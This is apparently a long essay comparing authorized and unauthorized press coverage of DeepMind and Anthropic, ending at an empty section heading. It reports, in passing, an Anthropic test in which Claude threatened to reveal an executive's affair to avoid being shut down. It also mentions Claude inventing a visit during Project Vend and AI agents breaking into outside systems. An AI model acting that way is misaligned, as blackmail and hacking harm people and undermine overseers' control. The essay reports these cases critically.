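The film and Mallaby's biography agree on the events of AlphaFold but treat its management differently. The film shows a team recovering from a setback. In Mallaby's account, the head of the team wanted to declare victory after DeepMind became the best in the world. Hassabis listened to the scientists argue, judged that they still had plenty of ideas, and overruled him. The team head, who had called the goal impossible, left, and his replacement succeeded. Neither guide to the film mentions the change of leader, though such summaries can miss things. Three people told reporters the Nobel story, and Google replied that the prize had never been an end in itself.

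Mallaby was most enthusiastic about the period after ChatGPT. He said at the launch that business schools would have predicted chaos from the merger with Google Brain, but that the combined lab had overtaken OpenAI in two and a half years. Nolan agreed that Gemini 3 had outperformed its rivals in late 2025. But an engineer told her that Google had begun making its mistakes the previous summer, when it worried about search and chat while competitors worked on coding. The success Mallaby described and the decline Nolan reported therefore overlap by several months. Either account could look wrong within a year, since one release can change a lab's ranking.

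The employees' complaint that Hassabis was absent seems at odds with the film. One engineer had never seen him walk around the Gemini area, and the former employee called him "known but not seen". Google replied that he was often in the London office, regularly visited Mountain View and covered both time zones. Kohs's footage suggests that all these accounts could be true, because Hassabis works at home until four in the morning and his engineers may not see that work. Nolan does not say which office the engineer worked in, which matters because Hassabis lives in London.

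The film's treatment of military work is its most outdated part. According to Video Highlight, viewers hear that Google promised, when it bought DeepMind, not to use the lab's technology for military surveillance. In 2018 Google also publicly pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, but it dropped that pledge in February 2025. This did not automatically cancel the separate promise about DeepMind, but someone watching the film over the 2025 holidays could easily have thought that Google still ruled out such work. Kohs could not have known about the change when he finished the film, but Google, which owned the film, put it on YouTube nine months after dropping the pledge.

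## Reporters invited into Anthropic

The best-known portraits of Anthropic come from journalists whose employers it does not control, although it chose which of them to let in. Google, by contrast, paid for and owned the most widely seen film about DeepMind. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, established Anthropic's public image in July 2023 with an article about an office full of worried engineers. Every later visitor has had to decide how to interpret that worry, because it makes the staff look conscientious and their product look powerful.

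### Kevin Roose's weeks in the office, 2023

In February 2023 Roose had a long conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. A few months after he wrote about it, Anthropic invited him to embed at its San Francisco headquarters while it prepared to release a new chatbot, Claude 2. *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* (Roose, 2023) describes the several weeks he spent interviewing executives and engineers and sitting in on product meetings. The company then had 160 employees and had raised more than $1 billion.

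Roose expected to hear optimistic talk about chatbots that tutor students and help cure diseases, but he soon found his hosts "more interested in scaring me". One employee often had trouble falling asleep because of AI. Another said over lunch that there was a 20 percent chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within ten years. Some compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, and a history of the atomic bomb was popular in the office. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told Roose that the gloom was not intentional. He said skeptical people joined the company, saw how fast its systems were improving, and became concerned.

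Anthropic had obvious commercial reasons to want Roose to visit when he did. It was about to offer the public a chatbot that it promoted as less likely than others to say harmful things, and Roose was known for having been frightened by a competitor's chatbot. His article came out on July 11, the same day as Claude 2, and he mentioned that readers could try the new chatbot.

Roose did not say why he thought Anthropic had picked him, but he wrote that the company's obsession with safety had been good for its image and had given executives more influence in Washington. Jack Clark, who led its policy work, had briefed members of Congress, and Dario Amodei had advised President Biden at a White House meeting. Roose also reported that skeptics suspected AI labs of exaggerating the danger as a roundabout form of marketing, since people might be curious to try a chatbot that could wipe out humanity.

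Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Roose that developers who truly believe language models could end humanity should stop building more advanced ones. Roose put the criticism to Amodei and printed his three arguments in reply:

- Researchers have to build powerful models to study their dangers, and if Anthropic never released any, people would use less safe ones.
- Some of the advances that make models dangerous also make them safer. His example was Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic gives a model a written list of principles and a second model checks and corrects its answers. A model that understands language well is better at noticing when it has broken a rule.
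- If everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only people who ignored such scruples would be left to do it.

Roose thought the argument about conscience was the least convincing. He wrote that it assumed Anthropic's motives would stay pure even if its safety efforts began to hurt its competitive position. Because Amodei had answered in full, readers could see where the reasoning was weak. More than three years later, Anthropic and its critics were still arguing about this assumption.

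Roose also found optimism at Anthropic that he might have missed if he had stayed only a day. Ben Mann, a co-founder, told him "I'm actually not too concerned", and at first Mann's calm seemed out of place. After spending more time there, Roose realized that many employees felt similarly. They worried obsessively about what would happen if nobody learned to control advanced AI in time, but they also believed that the problem could be solved.

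"Flattering" fairly describes the article's ending but not the rest. Roose came to find the company's anxiety reassuring and suggested that the founders of earlier technology companies could have used more of it. But he also wrote that he had "no clue" whether Constitutional AI worked, and he found Claude "dull and preachy". He discussed a leaked fundraising document in which Anthropic sought as much as $5 billion to train a model ten times as capable as the best then available. He also included details that a reporter hoping to be invited back could easily have left out. Anthropic had close ties to effective altruism, though it had distanced itself from the movement, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor, had invested more than $500 million in the company before his crypto exchange collapsed and prosecutors charged him with fraud.

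*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), a former junior employee's account that Anthropic did not arrange, describes the same office from October 2022 to May 2023, the months before Roose's article. While deciding whether to take the job, Vendrov told one of the co-founders that the government would do nothing about AI until it was far too late. The co-founder answered that serious people in Washington were watching closely, that he spoke to them regularly and that they trusted him. Vendrov thinks this was when he decided to join. A recruiter also asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to good causes, as all the co-founders had done.

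Vendrov's memories support Roose's impression that people at Anthropic saw their work as a mission. They also suggest how much some of its leaders enjoyed being influential, which is less visible in Roose's article. The evidence is thin, though. Vendrov wrote little down at the time and reconstructed the dialogue from memory more than three years later. He warned that intense moments are easier to remember, and that he chose ones he could share without violating the spirit of his confidentiality agreements.

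The early image has survived even though the company has changed enormously. In November 2026, after Anthropic's record-breaking stock market debut, *Machine Gods* (Roose and Newton, 2026) looked back at the company's early days. According to NPR's summary, fewer than 200 workers in a cramped office obsessed over safety and "viewed business as an afterthought". Roose's original article is a better guide to that period because it shows that Anthropic was already thinking about business. It opens with harried engineers finishing a product and a team planning for launch day, at a company that wanted $5 billion.

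### What Gideon Lewis-Kraus saw in the lunchroom

Lewis-Kraus first visited Anthropic in May 2025. He returned over several months and interviewed dozens of people before The New Yorker published his article in February 2026, by which time investors valued the company at $350 billion. Eight of the ten floors were closed to him and he had an escort even to the bathroom, so most of what he could watch for himself took place in a café and a lunchroom.

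Lewis-Kraus wrote about Project Vend, an experiment in which Claude ran a small shop in the lunchroom. He arrived while it was going wrong. Anthropic had instructed Claude to make a profit by stocking popular products, but Claude charged three dollars for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could take one for free. When someone offered $100 for a $15 pack of soft drinks, it only promised to keep the offer in mind. One day in April, an accidental fire sale of tungsten cubes cut the shop's net worth by 17 percent. Claude also complained about an employee of Andon Labs, the company that restocked the shelves, and said it had phoned the firm's main office. When a founder of Andon Labs told Claude there was no such office, it said it remembered going there in person and gave the Simpsons' address.

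Before the article appeared, Anthropic had published its own account of Project Vend in June 2025, with many of the same mishaps. But Lewis-Kraus saw the experiment before the company had decided how to tell the story, and he noticed details that a research summary would probably omit, such as a bag of rotting potatoes among the chilled goods. He also heard how people talked about Claude when they were not presenting research. He wrote that employees at other technology companies gossip about the executives, while at Anthropic everyone gossips about Claude. Joshua Batson, a mathematician who studies the model's inner workings, usually says "please" and "thank you" to it at home but is less polite at work.

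A researcher also spoke frankly to him about an experiment that had already made headlines. In 2025 Anthropic had Claude manage email at an invented company, where it read that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude often threatened to expose the affair. The researcher said the team had wanted results it could describe to policymakers, vivid enough to make the risk feel real to people who had never thought about it.

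A spokesperson would probably have phrased this more carefully, because it lets critics say that Anthropic designs experiments to frighten the government. It does not mean that the researchers faked the result, just as engineers who film a crash test for an audience do not fake the damage. But knowing the experiment's purpose makes readers less likely to mistake the scenario for an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. They would have had trouble learning that purpose from the published research alone, and a leaker might not have thought it worth mentioning.

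Lewis-Kraus found that some of the staff were worried about themselves. In *Can Anthropic Control What It's Building?* (2026), a New Yorker podcast, he discussed engineers who wrote far less code by hand than before because their own tools were taking over their work. That anxiety is real, and probably painful for people who had spent years learning the craft. But Anthropic can comfortably let a reporter hear about it, since a programmer's fear of being replaced by Claude suggests that Claude programs well.

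One commentary, *The New Yorker Spent 10,000 Words on Claude*, called the article the best AI profile of 2026 and also "a masterclass in elegant evasion". It complained that Lewis-Kraus had buried the most alarming experiments under 6,000 words about tungsten cubes and vending machines, and that he used uncertainty about what Claude is as an excuse not to draw conclusions. The complaint about emphasis is reasonable, because someone who stopped halfway would be more amused than alarmed. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because researchers do not know whether these systems are intelligent, and a confident answer would have made the article tidier but less accurate. Lewis-Kraus took his position from Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, who thinks it is acceptable not to know.

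A reader, an academic author, raised a more serious problem under the magazine's repost. Lewis-Kraus had introduced the article by writing that, with very few exceptions, he found the people at Anthropic "to be people of integrity". The reader asked how he could say this without mentioning the $1.5 billion that Anthropic had agreed to pay in 2025 to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. The reader said nine of their own books were among those stolen.

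Lewis-Kraus and his reader could both be right. A reporter who spends months interviewing researchers can judge their honesty fairly well but learns little about what other employees downloaded several years earlier. The authors learned about the downloads through a lawsuit. A writer who vouches for the integrity of a company's staff ought to tell readers about the piracy and let them decide how much it matters.

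Still, the article is not entirely flattering. Lewis-Kraus plainly liked many of the people he met, but he was less impressed by the company's account of itself. Daniela Amodei, the president, has said that none of the founders wanted to start a company. Lewis-Kraus was willing to take such claims at face value, but wrote that they "seem a little silly in retrospect", given the company's valuation.

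### Other visitors in 2026

Two weeks before The New Yorker's article, The Atlantic published a harsher one, *Anthropic Is at War With Itself* (Wong, 2026), by Matteo Wong, who had also spent time with Anthropic. The subtitle described a company that shouts about AI's dangers but "can't quite bring itself to slow down".

The portrayal of Anthropic as a company at war with itself over slowing down is unflattering, but it is close to the criticism that Liang made in 2023 and that Amodei had been answering for years. It also helps Anthropic, because it assumes that some people there are sincerely worried and want to slow down. A reporter who started with the writers whose books Anthropic downloaded would have criticized the company for something else, and would not have needed to determine what its engineers felt.

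Joe Hagan wrote a profile for Vanity Fair, and Emily Chang's film for Bloomberg came out in June 2026. Latent Space's *Claude Code's Next Era* (2026) gives a timeline of what else Anthropic was doing. In May, when its annualized revenue was $47 billion, Anthropic closed what the podcast called the largest fundraise of all time. In June it launched two models, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, and a product called Claude Tag. It released Opus 5 in July and two more models in August.

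The film's date alone is weak evidence that Anthropic timed it to help the launches or please its new investors, because a company that releases something important every month will be near a launch whenever a journalist finishes a piece. Roose, however, reported that Anthropic had invited him to watch it prepare for a particular release.

Kelsey Piper, who had exposed OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024, went inside Anthropic for a report published in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) discussed her report in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a blog post of October 27, and noted that the company had just filed its S-1, which American regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic completed the sale within a month.

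American securities law restricts how companies may publicize themselves while they prepare to sell shares, so their executives have a legal as well as a commercial reason to watch what they say. In 2004 Google reprinted a Playboy interview with its founders in its prospectus because the magazine had published it just before the offering. When Roose visited Anthropic, it had 160 people, who seemed happy to talk about human extinction over lunch. By autumn 2026, reporters there were dealing with people whose remarks could raise securities law issues and whose own shares were about to become much easier to sell.

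Readers had some reason to expect hard questions from Piper because of her reputation, and Anthropic presumably knew this when it let her in. But her work on OpenAI depended on leaked documents. On an official visit, even a skilled investigator depends mostly on what her hosts show her, unless someone at the company decides to show her more.

### Whether the worry is good for business

At a Council on Foreign Relations event, the council's president, Michael Froman, told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's talk of putting its mission first "all marketing". The computer scientist Cal Newport made a similar complaint in The New York Times in June 2026, after Anthropic published "When A.I. Builds Itself", a report on whether AI might soon design its own successors. In a passage reproduced in West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel*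 (2026), he called the report "a classic of the form: a scary-sounding report". The blog post's title refers to his earlier suggestion that Anthropic should receive a Nobel Prize in marketing.

Candor about danger could help Anthropic. Customers may assume that a dangerous model is also a capable one. Lawmakers who are nervous about AI want advice from someone who seems to share their concern, and recruits like Vendrov want to work where the important decisions are made. Invited reporters make the message more credible, because an engineer who tells The New York Times about sleepless nights is more persuasive than an advertisement. Anthropic could get this benefit without coaching anyone, by hiring worried people and letting reporters spend time with them.

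The best reply is that these people were worried about AI before they had chatbots to sell, so they could not have adopted the worry as a sales tactic. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it had become too commercial. Many early employees came from effective altruism, whose members were anxious about AI when most experts thought such fears absurd. Roose recalled that one researcher had compared fear of killer robots to fear of overpopulation on Mars.

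In 2022, Anthropic built a version of Claude months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but gave up the chance to release first because employees feared how people might misuse it. ChatGPT then became a worldwide success. A company using fear mainly as a sales technique would have been foolish to hold back its product at that point.

This is good evidence that the worry is sincere, but it does not show that the worry was ever commercially useless. Anthropic had investors before it had customers, and Roose reported that much of its early money came from wealthy people connected to effective altruism, including Jaan Tallinn, who helped found Skype, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They were presumably more willing to fund a lab that shared their fears. Raising money from people who agree with you is not dishonest, but it means that concern about AI has helped fund Anthropic for almost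 as long as the company has existed.

Some critics accept that the staff are sincere and find this more troubling than hypocrisy. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argued that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively and even to challenge the American government. On her page *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, the technology critic Molly White reproduced a passage that makes the same argument. According to the passage, Anthropic's safety justifications work because "to Anthropic, they aren't justifications". People who believe that they alone take the danger seriously can excuse repeated decisions that look cynical or naive to everyone else.

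This explains the visitors' reports better than the marketing theory does. It does not assume that hundreds of employees kept up an act in front of reporters for weeks, and it fits both the insomnia and the fundraising. If it is right, showing that the engineers mean what they say does not answer the critics, because sincere people can still rationalize their decisions. Reporters would also have trouble telling whether the company had good reasons or only good excuses, since they would hear much the same things either way.

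The sacrifices Anthropic has been willing to make for its beliefs are more informative. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published a list of things that made him wonder what kind of company it was. Anthropic had signed deals for $500 billion of computing power and was spending heavily on speeding up AI research. It had also revised its safety policy, dropping earlier commitments to slow down or stop, whatever competitors did, if it could not give enough assurance about the risks.

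Amodei replied at length, and Mowshowitz reproduced his answer. He listed choices from the previous year that he said had cost the company money. Anthropic had backed SB 53, a California law on AI safety, when regulation was politically risky. It had put strict safeguards on biological questions, delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China and clashed with the Pentagon. He considered the computing deals ordinary business and defended the new safety policy as necessary flexibility. He admitted that the company could have handled some matters better, including a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration after Claude had hacked outsiders.

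Mowshowitz agreed that the items on Amodei's list had required large sacrifices, though he thought circumstances had forced several of them on the company. They are still better evidence of concern than anything an employee said over lunch, because a company that only wanted to seem worried could say such things without giving anything up. The dropped commitments are the most important item on Calvin's list for the same reason. Keeping a promise to stop regardless of competitors would have required a very large sacrifice, and Anthropic dropped the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it.

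Roose had identified this risk in 2023, when he doubted that the company's motives would survive a conflict between safety and its competitive position. Amodei's defense had barely changed either. He told Roose that Anthropic had to release models for people to have safe ones, and he told Calvin that it could raise standards across the industry much more effectively from the frontier. His consistency counts in his favor, but the same argument would justify loosening any safety rule that threatened to make Anthropic fall behind. An engineer who lies awake worrying about what a less careful company might build could sincerely agree with that argument.

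## Reporting on Anthropic from people who spoke without permission

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and the company closed the day worth about $1.76 trillion. Over the next nine days, The Washington Post, Axios and Fortune each published an account of the company that relied on people who spoke without its permission. The Information had run a long profile of Dario Amodei in August, when investors expected the offering within weeks. All four outlets covered subjects that Roose, Lewis-Kraus and other invited writers had written about, so readers can compare what people at Anthropic tell invited writers with what they tell reporters in private.

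### Who spoke, and how Anthropic replied

For "Inside an AI prophet's secretive visions for humanity's future", the Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic's ethos, including several current and former employees. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces long passages of the article. Sources asked for anonymity to avoid retaliation from the company. They described a close-knit staff who call themselves Ants and treat certain beliefs as obvious, such as that AI will inevitably surpass people and that the United States must limit China's AI. A former employee who left in 2026 said people at Anthropic felt they would "put on our capes" and gather great power, and that they considered it responsible to gather more because they were the responsible ones.

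The Post also found a 2022 memo by Amodei in court records. In it, he put the chance that AGI would lead to "the destruction or permanent stunting of humanity" at 20 to 30 percent, and wrote that truly capable AI seemed more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Roose heard a similar figure from an employee over lunch a year later. The memo is better evidence than that conversation on whether the fear was a sales tactic, because Amodei wrote it for colleagues rather than customers, when Anthropic had no chatbot on the market. He may still have wanted to motivate his colleagues.

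The other striking document is a screenshot of a hiring manager's text telling an unsuccessful candidate that Anthropic's "culture interview" was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". Anthropic required the interview even for back-office and policy jobs, and its public careers page mentioned it in 2022. The manager was probably joking, and one such text is weak evidence that Anthropic resembles a cult. The Post also quoted Amodei's speech on the morning of the offering, in which he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe.

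The Information's *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* (2026) relied more on investors and on people who had known Amodei for years. Seven of its sources had worked with him at OpenAI. One major investor called him "more of a religious leader than he is a CEO". At a meeting earlier in the year, a director suggested a publicity campaign about AI's benefits, such as new drugs. Amodei refused because the stakes were "more existential". During the World Cup, Anthropic ran a commercial that opened with dark images, including a row of tombstones.

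Amodei's defenders in the profile include Brad Carson, a former congressman who called him "extremely principled", and people close to Amodei. Anthropic funds Carson's political nonprofit. The company may have been happy for some of the friendlier unnamed sources to talk, or even arranged it, so the profile probably isn't purely unauthorized.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, reported that both companies had unreleased models so powerful that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Axios talked to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some people in the debates wanted to keep the strongest models inside the companies, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees at several labs thought executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks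 were.

Anthropic's spokesperson did not deny the debates in the reply that Axios printed. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," the spokesperson said, adding that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. For example, the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

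The two dozen sources, a large number for a news story, were spread across two companies and included some people outside both, so a reader cannot tell how many worked at Anthropic. It is also unclear whether "many employees" means most of the safety researchers or a few dozen people out of thousands.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) had fewer sources with inside knowledge: three former employees and two people familiar with the company. They told Fortune that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Five people are enough to make this mild claim believable.

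The harshest criticism in the Fortune article came from a named source outside the company, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. He said many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". His remark is evidence of Anthropic's reputation among people who work on AI safety, but little evidence of what working there is like. A company spokesperson replied that Anthropic wanted a "race to the top", in which labs compete to be safe, and that it remained true to its vision. The reply addressed the accusation of betrayal but not the former employees' point about growth.

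### Belief in the mission

Invited and uninvited reporters agree that most people at Anthropic believe in what they are doing, and none of the four reports describes employees who privately mock the mission. The writers and their sources differ in how they feel about that belief. Roose came to find the employees' anxiety reassuring, while the former employee who talked about capes thought it self-important.

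The Information and the Post both report that employees call Amodei's twice-monthly companywide talks "Dario's Vision Quests" or something close to it, and that he talks about war, politics and the future of society. Palazzolo, in *The Cult of Anthropic*, wrote that the talks had "more than slight religious overtones". Amodei had already described them himself in February, when Fortune (2026) quoted him calling the meeting a "DVQ" and explaining that he used it to speak candidly about his vision for the company. He and his anonymous critics agree on what happens at the meetings and why he holds them, but someone who has never attended one can't easily judge whether they feel more like a sermon or a briefing.

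The accounts do conflict over money. In the same article, Amodei said that at Anthropic "everyone has faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason". Six months later, Axios reported that he worried employees were joining for the wrong reasons. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews*, found that interviewers had begun to raise the subject of money directly with applicants.

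Amodei may have been sincere both times. The company was growing fast, and the offering made hundreds of employees millionaires. But a guest in February would have heard only about the faith, and readers learned of the worry because someone told Axios. Amodei still treats recruits' convictions as useful. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that he wants people who chose Anthropic to explain their decision to the companies they turned down. After five such conversations, he said, the other company "gets really sick of it", and presumably he hopes it will then change.

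Vendrov's memoir suggests that concern about existential risk never motivated everyone at Anthropic. When he joined in late 2022, about forty people worked there. At lunch, someone said they were all there because they worried about existential risk. A teammate replied that some of them were there because they thought the technology was "really cool". After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and they changed the subject.

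An official visitor probably couldn't have seen this, because nobody at that table was explaining the company to an outsider. If Vendrov remembers correctly, the staff expected one another to be worried, and being even slightly less worried felt out of place. He also recalls agreeing to the recruiter's equity pledge while unsure whether the job depended on it.

These are small moments, and Vendrov tells readers not to take them as a description of "what Anthropic is like". He relied on memory and changed some personal details. But a few lines come from a journal he kept at the time, which makes them stronger evidence than the dialogue. He wrote one of them, "I guess this is what a high performance environment looks like," after his manager told him that if he wanted to work on projects he believed in, he should work more hours and do both.

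### Disagreement inside the company

Invited visitors heard plenty of worry at Anthropic, mostly about AI itself, other companies or the future of programming jobs. Mills, however, heard that employees distrusted their own executives. People with direct knowledge of what releasing the new models could mean told Axios they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. This difference in the facts reported is important because Anthropic's defense of building dangerous technology depends on its leaders being willing to stop.

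Roose and Lewis-Kraus did not necessarily miss a revolt, because some of the distrust probably developed after most of the invited visitors had left. Lewis-Kraus published in February 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed break-ins by its own models. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September over safety. On the day of the offering, he spoke outside the company's headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction.

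The staff and Amodei also disagree less about the danger than the Axios headline might suggest. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, wrote publicly that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", quoting an essay by Amodei. The chief executive and his worried researchers seem to disagree mostly about what the company should do next and whether he will do it.

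Hubinger's post also shows that some people at Anthropic can voice alarm under their own names. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried, Mills and Curi, 2026) described a small group of researchers at OpenAI and other leading labs who openly challenge executives and clash with company strategy. Some of them are among the best paid and most sought-after scientists in the world, and a rival would hire them within days. An employee in finance or recruiting has less protection. Anonymous reporting is therefore most useful for learning what less prominent staff think, although readers seldom know which kind of employee is talking.

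The Post's sources said they feared retaliation. Their fear is a fact about the company's culture, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic has punished anyone. Piper's stories about OpenAI's exit agreements offered stronger evidence on this point because she could print the clause that put people's equity at risk.

### Secrecy

Anthropic's secrecy is the easiest subject to compare across authorized and independent accounts, because invited reporters saw it firsthand. The Information's profile describes a "bunkerlike mentality" that confuses outsiders and makes employees intensely loyal. This is compatible with what Lewis-Kraus saw on his visits, though he described it more kindly.

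The Information reports that in 2018, when Amodei led safety work at OpenAI, he began pushing for the lab to review its research before publication for "information hazards", knowledge that could do harm if it spread. He often wrote memos on a computer not connected to any network and handed out printed copies. His teams kept many of their code repositories and Slack channels private, although people at OpenAI were used to seeing everything. One former colleague said Amodei refused to travel to China because he feared being kidnapped.

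These memories also bear on Hao's 2019 visit to OpenAI. She traced the lab's growing secrecy mainly to competition and the need for money. If Amodei's former colleagues are right, some of the pressure for secrecy came from him, as head of safety, because he thought openness was dangerous. Some of them clashed with him at the time or resented his caution, so they may exaggerate his oddities. But Vendrov describes a similar atmosphere at Anthropic a few years later. He recalls an FBI agent telling a companywide meeting that foreign intelligence agencies were probably already targeting them.

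Employees seem to have spoken quite freely inside Anthropic. A person close to Amodei told The Information that employees could argue with him on Slack and he would answer "in good faith as a peer". Vendrov, who was unhappy there and had no reason to flatter its leaders, also found them very responsive to criticism, although he could never win the arguments. Employees who feel free to contradict their chief executive on Slack can still be afraid to call a reporter.

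The word "secretive" in the Post's headline fits Anthropic's research and its building better than it fits Amodei's visions. He presents those to the whole staff twice a month and has published many of them in essays.

### Safety against speed

The Information reported a case in which Anthropic apparently stuck to its motives under the kind of commercial pressure that had worried Roose. In 2025, researchers became concerned that the Claude 4 models might be especially good at helping someone make a biological weapon, so Anthropic built filters to flag dangerous conversations. The filters were expensive to run and also often flagged harmless conversations. When the finance team complained about the effect on profit margins, Amodei insisted on keeping the filters.

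The story rests on one person's account, so it should be treated with some caution. But it is more informative than a statement of principle made to a visitor, because it involves a particular product and colleagues who wanted the opposite. It is also favorable to Anthropic and comes from a report the company did not control.

The same profile lists compromises. Amodei has written that democracies should use AI to weaken autocracies from within, yet Anthropic accepted investment from the governments of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. He wrote in an internal message that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". Anthropic pays Elon Musk's SpaceX more than $1 billion a month for computing. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time on the record that the company had loosened its safety policy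 because unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Kaplan's explanation is about as damaging as anything the anonymous sources said, and Amodei gave similar reasoning in his interview with Roose. Invited and uninvited reporters mostly agree about what Anthropic has done when safety and speed conflict, but they disagree about whether necessity excuses it.

Vendrov's memoir suggests that Anthropic was under commercial pressure before the stock offering. In November 2022 he had hoped to help decide how the company would put its models to good use, but found that others had already made most of the decisions. Anthropic was pursuing "boring use cases like automating customer support" to bring in revenue, which would help it raise money to train bigger models. The staff were uneasy about wealth even then. After a sushi chef served the office one evening, a co-founder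 wrote on Slack that he would have preferred rice and beans.

The offering did give more people a say. One fund manager quoted by The Information wished Amodei would "stop scaring everyone", while some of the researchers Mills spoke to wanted him to stop training new models. Eric Ries, an entrepreneur who has advised Amodei on governance, pointed out that a company that constantly needs money for chips has to keep investors happy. "What happens when the stock price goes down?" he asked. By November 28, according to Nolan, Anthropic's market value had fallen from $1.76 trillion to closer to $1 trillion.

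Amodei had already promised, in a statement after the offering, that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*). Leaks cannot show whether he will keep that promise, because nobody inside the company knows yet.

### What Anthropic told investors

Before selling its shares, Anthropic published a prospectus describing its business and its risks. The prospectus is the company's own account, but investors can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 if it contains a materially false or misleading statement, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too.

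Nolan quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning doesn't prove that the company believes this, even though investors can sue over a prospectus. They sue over risks that a company left out or played down, and hardly ever over one it exaggerated, so lawyers have good reason to include every risk they can think of. The warning is better evidence that Anthropic was willing to put its most alarming claim in front of the investors who were tired of hearing it.

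Legal liability is more useful for facts that can be counted, such as headcount. The Information put Anthropic's staff at more than 3,000 in August and reported that executives did not plan to add many people. Fortune put the number at more than 5,000 in November. Anthropic may have hired about 2,000 people in three months despite those plans, or the two publications may have counted differently. American companies usually state their headcount in a prospectus, and because they are legally liable for what it says, it would be a better source than another unnamed person.

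A prospectus is less useful for learning about a lab's culture. At the Nasdaq on the day of the offering, Daniela Amodei said that Anthropic differed from other technology companies largely because of its "safety-first" culture. Judges often dismiss phrases this vague as promotion that no sensible investor would rely on, so a company risks little by using them in any setting. Reporters still have to talk to Anthropic's employees to find out whether the description is accurate.

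### A rumor and some headlines

The four reports rest on interviews and documents, but other unauthorized stories about Anthropic had much less evidence. In September 2026, the technology site Futurism published *Cult of Anthropic Insiders Rumored to Be Worshipping Claude as a God* (Tangermann, 2026), which repeated a rumor that some Anthropic engineers worship the company's AI. Tangermann got this from Sean Thomas, a writer for The Spectator, who called it a rumor and added "If true". Tangermann did not cite an engineer, a witness or a document.

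A day later, Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Engineers Are 'Worshipping' Claude as a Digital God* (2026) made the story sound firmer by leaving "rumored" out of its headline, although its summary still called the reports unverified. Someone who saw both headlines could easily have thought that two publications had confirmed the story, when neither had.

Citing The Information, Tangermann also wrote that applicants to Anthropic had to "pledge allegiance to AI safety" and take a psychological profiling test. In that article, Palazzolo introduces this part of the hiring process by its usual name, the behavioral interview, and notes that most firms hold one. But she also reports that some researchers call Anthropic's employees "cultish", and her headline called the company a cult. The worship rumor probably spread because it resembled what better reporters had already written.

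Futurism had treated another story more loosely in August, when *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) relayed the Axios report about Amodei's concern over recruits. According to Landymore's text, Axios had cited one source familiar with the matter, who said Amodei was concerned that new hires were joining for the money. Axios later wrote that he was worried about people coming "for the wrong reasons". Amodei had not made the statement in the headline. The concern was about new hires rather than employees in general, and Futurism added the word "rats".

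Regular readers of Futurism would probably recognize the headline as sarcasm, especially with "Whatever you say, boss" underneath. People who saw it in search results would lack that context. Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles* retold the same report soberly and used "reportedly" correctly, but still called the remark the latest in a series of his public challenges to AI hiring. The report came from an unnamed person who had described Amodei's worry to a reporter, not from a public remark.

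Other outlets can distort good reporting in the same way when they republish it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of The Information's profile, ran under a headline describing Amodei as having no interest at all in making money. In the original, this line came from one investor's private notes, which listed it as a risk of buying into the company. Within days, 星島日報's *Anthropic爆驚人內幕 「企業文化如邪教」* (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper's version of the Post article, had turned a hiring manager's joke about an interview into a headline comparing Anthropic's corporate culture to a cult.

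## Who owns and pays for coverage of AI labs

AI companies now sometimes pay for coverage as well as serving as sources for it. Google had already paid for and distributed a film about DeepMind when OpenAI announced, on April 2, 2026, that it was buying the Technology Business Programming Network (TBPN), a live online talk show popular with founders, investors and executives in Silicon Valley. The announcement came four days before The New Yorker published its investigation of Altman.

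### What OpenAI bought

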